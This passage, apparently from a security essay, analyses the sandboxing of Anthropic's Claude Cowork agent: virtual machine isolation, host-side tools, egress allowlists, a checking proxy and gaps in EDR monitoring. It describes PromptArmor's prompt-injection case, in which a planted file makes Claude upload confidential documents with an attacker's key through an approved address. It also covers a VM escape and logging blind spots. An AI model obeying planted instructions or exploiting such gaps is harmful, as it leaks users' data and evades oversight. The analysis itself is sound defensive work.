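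Developers can at least read the commands. A bookkeeper might have to approve `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" from the current folder and its subfolders. Few bookkeepers could tell this from a command that deletes the invoices, so asking them would add very little protection. Anthropic concluded that such users need a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on their judgement.

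Anthropic's advice at launch did not quite fit that conclusion. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* points out that Anthropic told users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, and agrees with Simon Willison that this is unfair to ask of people who don't program.

### A second computer without the user's passwords

The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, using Apple's and Microsoft's virtualization software. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel, file system and process table (the kernel's list of running programs). A program inside it therefore could not find and inspect the bookkeeper's browser, as a program running outside it under the bookkeeper's account often can.

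Anthropic's design made two folders available in the machine, the one the user had chosen and one containing Claude's settings. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The last option would suit the bookkeeper, who needs Claude to save a table but not to delete invoices. The software that enforces these limits has to follow symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, before it checks a path. Otherwise, a link inside the invoice folder can lead to a file outside it.

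The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted password store. The virtual machine received only a token for the current session, with fewer rights than the user's login. If the token leaked, revoking it would not affect that login.

At first, the agent loop also ran inside the machine, alongside the code that Claude wrote. Ubl and Arora rank this arrangement low because the code can read the harness's keys, but in Cowork the code could not reach the keychain and had little to read. Anthropic saw an advantage over Claude Code, because no component in the first version of Cowork could let a command run outside the machine. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so an injected instruction or a tired user's approval can let a command out.

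The virtual machine's outer boundary provided most of the protection. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis of the Mac version, found that the main service in the machine ran with full administrator rights and that the machine's own firewall had no rules. Other layers restricted the network, which made these weaknesses less serious. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the machine's kernel and should keep working even if an attacker takes full control inside the machine.

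### What Anthropic moved out of the machine

When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork did not work at all if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, file and web tools now keep working when the virtual machine is down, while shell commands report that the workspace is unavailable.

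Anthropic judged that the move weakened security only minimally, because the virtual machine still controls which files and addresses the code can reach. This is mostly right, since the loop is ordinary software that Anthropic wrote, and the code most likely to be hostile is what Claude writes under an attacker's influence. But the move also put Claude's file tools and web fetching on the user's computer, where the app's permission checks restrict them. A mistake in those checks, such as the one with symbolic links, could now expose the bookkeeper's other files directly.

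Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which give Claude access to something on the user's computer, such as a database, out of the virtual machine and onto the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were harder to audit and tended to break when it updated, and those that needed to work with another program on the host had to run on the host anyway.

| Part of Cowork | Where it ran after the change | What limited it |
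|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and model-written code | The virtual machine | The machine's file and network controls |
| Agent loop, file tools and web fetching | The user's computer | Permission checks in the Claude app |
| Local MCP servers | The user's computer, under the user's account | Whatever that account may do |

Local tool servers, in the last row, are the weak point. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers a version for US government agencies that still uses the local virtual machine, confirms that these servers run outside that machine under the user's own account. A local server can therefore open any file the bookkeeper can, and the list of approved network addresses does not apply to its traffic. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets a company's administrators decide which to allow. That comparison is fair, but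 the bookkeeper is no better at judging a tool server than a shell command, so the shop should turn off local servers unless somebody has checked them.

The keychain also has exceptions. In the government version, the app uses the operating system's protection to encrypt the login tokens for Microsoft 365 and for connectors added by an administrator. But if a plugin includes its own server, Windows and Linux computers store the user's login to that server unencrypted.

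Claude can also control the user's own Chrome browser if the user installs an extension. Pluto Security notes that this happens outside the virtual machine, with the user's real cookies. For the bookkeeper, that could include a logged-in session at the bank.

### The user's files and the attacker's key

Code in the virtual machine could contact only a short list of approved addresses. The list included `api.anthropic.com`, which programs use to access Anthropic's models, because Cowork needed it to function. That address offers other services, including one that stores files in a customer's account.

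In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user connected a folder of confidential property documents and added a file from the internet that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read the file and followed the instructions to upload a document from the folder using that key. The network filter allowed the request because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. The document, a loan estimate containing part of a social security number, arrived in the attacker's account. Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of these steps.

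The attacker stole no credentials. The user's passwords stayed in the keychain, and the key in the request was the attacker's own. The virtual machine's isolation also worked, since Claude read only files in the folder the user had connected. If a supplier had planted such a file among a shop's invoices, the bookkeeper's documents outside that folder would have been safe, but the supplier might have learned what the shop's other suppliers had charged.

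Keeping the user's key away from the model does not prevent this attack, because the attacker supplies a different key. A proxy like Docker's would probably have foiled it by accident. The proxy is meant to supply the right key, so it overwrites the login header for a service it recognises, and the upload would have gone to the user's own account.

PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and reports that a similar attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which was then known for resisting injections better. These single demonstrations do not show how often the attack would succeed. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

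Anthropic groups this leak with its phishing exercise and argues that in both cases its defences in the model had nothing unusual to detect. The argument is less convincing for this leak, because the instruction came from a document rather than the user. Training against prompt injection is meant to catch such instructions, and the request involved an unfamiliar key. A better model might well have refused, but Anthropic is right that the network filter should have blocked the request either way.

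The planted file stays in the folder until somebody deletes it, so Claude may read it again in the next session. Anthropic expects this kind of persistence to become a larger problem as agents keep more of their memory and files between sessions.

### Approving an address approves everything it offers

Anthropic had thought of its list as the destinations that Claude was allowed to contact. After the leak, it came to regard each entry as approval of every function that a program can reach at that address. Anthropic had approved its own address so that Cowork could use the model, and this approval also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

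The same reasoning applies to addresses that look harmless, such as GitHub's, where anyone with an account can upload files as well as download code. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) records a related flaw in Claude Code. The program's web-fetching tool had pre-approved the address of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, which gave attackers a way to get information out.

An egress list is still worth having. The virtual machine blocked nearly every other address, so an attacker could not have sent the loan estimate to a server of their own. But when someone decides which sites to list, a site's reputation matters less than whether strangers can hold accounts there and whether it accepts uploads. A company's own statistics server, which only returns figures, is a much safer entry than a large, reputable public platform.

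The list of approved addresses an administrator sees may also be incomplete. In the government version of the desktop app, an administrator can leave the list empty to stop Claude's code from using the network, but in releases before 2.37337.0 the code could still contact the Claude service's own address. Someone reviewing an empty list would have had no reason to think about what that address offered.

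### A check on whose key it is

Anthropic could not stop the leak by removing its own address from the approved list, so it began inspecting the requests sent there. A proxy intercepts traffic from the virtual machine to Anthropic's API and passes a request only if it carries the session token that Cowork gave that machine. A request with the attacker's key fails this check. If a hijacked program used the session token instead, the request would pass, but an upload should end up in the user's own account, where the attacker can't read it. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which would be another way around the filter.

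Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because a request from Cowork with the attacker's key is indistinguishable from a legitimate request from the attacker's own computer. Only software at the virtual machine's end can detect where the request started.

The repair covers only Anthropic's API, because Pluto Security found that the proxy decrypts no other traffic. For other approved sites, including GitHub and the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, the proxy checks the site's name and passes the connection through still encrypted, so it can't check whose account a request to GitHub uses. Pluto Security does not report an attack through any of these sites, but the design leaves the same kind of leak possible through each of them. To check every service this way, Anthropic would have to know how each one handles logins and read much more of its users' traffic.

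Anthropic says the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, while Pluto Security says it runs on the host. Pluto Security's own evidence seems to favour Anthropic's account, because the proxy's certificate bears the name of a service that Pluto Security found running inside the machine. The location matters because an attacker with full control of the machine could probably tamper with a proxy inside it, and an outer filter that checks only addresses would then let the upload through again.

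The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in the Linux kernel to take over Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac, then read login keys and cloud credentials on the host. This worked because the virtual machine had access to all the user's files, and only controls inside it restricted ordinary programs to the chosen folder. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix. In May it had written that standard components such as virtual machines and kernels had been dependable and that its own additions had failed. The July finding complicates that account a little because the first failure was in Linux, one of the standard components, but the damage would have been much smaller if Anthropic had shared only the chosen folder with the virtual machine.

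### The move to Anthropic's servers

Cowork has run its tasks in the cloud by default since 7 July 2026 (Bonggolto, 2026, *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work*). Running them there avoids the escape to the user's computer, but Anthropic's public reasons were mostly about convenience. An Anthropic employee explained that people disliked the local virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery and speed, and that their work stopped when they closed the laptop (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*).

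Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the newer arrangement. Each session gets a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, which contains both the agent loop and the code that Claude writes. Anthropic had separated these two in Managed Agents. The sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours, and the tokens for outside services never enter it, so hostile code would again find little to steal. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which code inside cannot reconfigure. This makes the proxy more secure than one inside the virtual machine. However, the overview mentions only a check on destinations, and a destination check alone failed to stop the leak in January.

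If the bookkeeper's invoices are on a laptop, the sandbox has to request each file through the desktop app, which must be online and checks that the file is in a connected folder. The files that Claude opens then go to Anthropic's servers for processing. A company that chose the local version to keep its documents on its own computers may not want this. Existing desktop installations can still run Cowork locally.

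### What a company's security staff can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack, such as an unfamiliar program reading hundreds of documents and then contacting the internet. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor what Claude was doing. Claude's code ran in a virtual machine, which prevented it from inspecting the host. But the whole virtual machine appears to the host as a single process, so the security software could not inspect the code running inside it.

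Anthropic offered event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. In June 2026, Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs or in its Compliance API, which lets companies retrieve records of how their employees use Claude. By October, the Compliance API covered it. EDR still can't observe Cowork, because it can't see inside the local virtual machine and cloud sessions don't run on the company's computers. Anthropic advises companies whose rules require such monitoring to consider this before adopting Cowork.

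The app keeps detailed records on the user's computer. Pluto Security found full histories of Claude's tool calls in files that other programs could read. Some of these files remained after the user had deleted the session. The records would help an investigator, but they also put copies of what Claude read outside the virtual machine.

Even a good log might not have revealed the January attack. A record of network destinations would have shown a successful request to Anthropic's own service, and Cowork makes such requests constantly. An investigator could have found the attacker's key in the full text of the command, but would have needed a reason to look for it.
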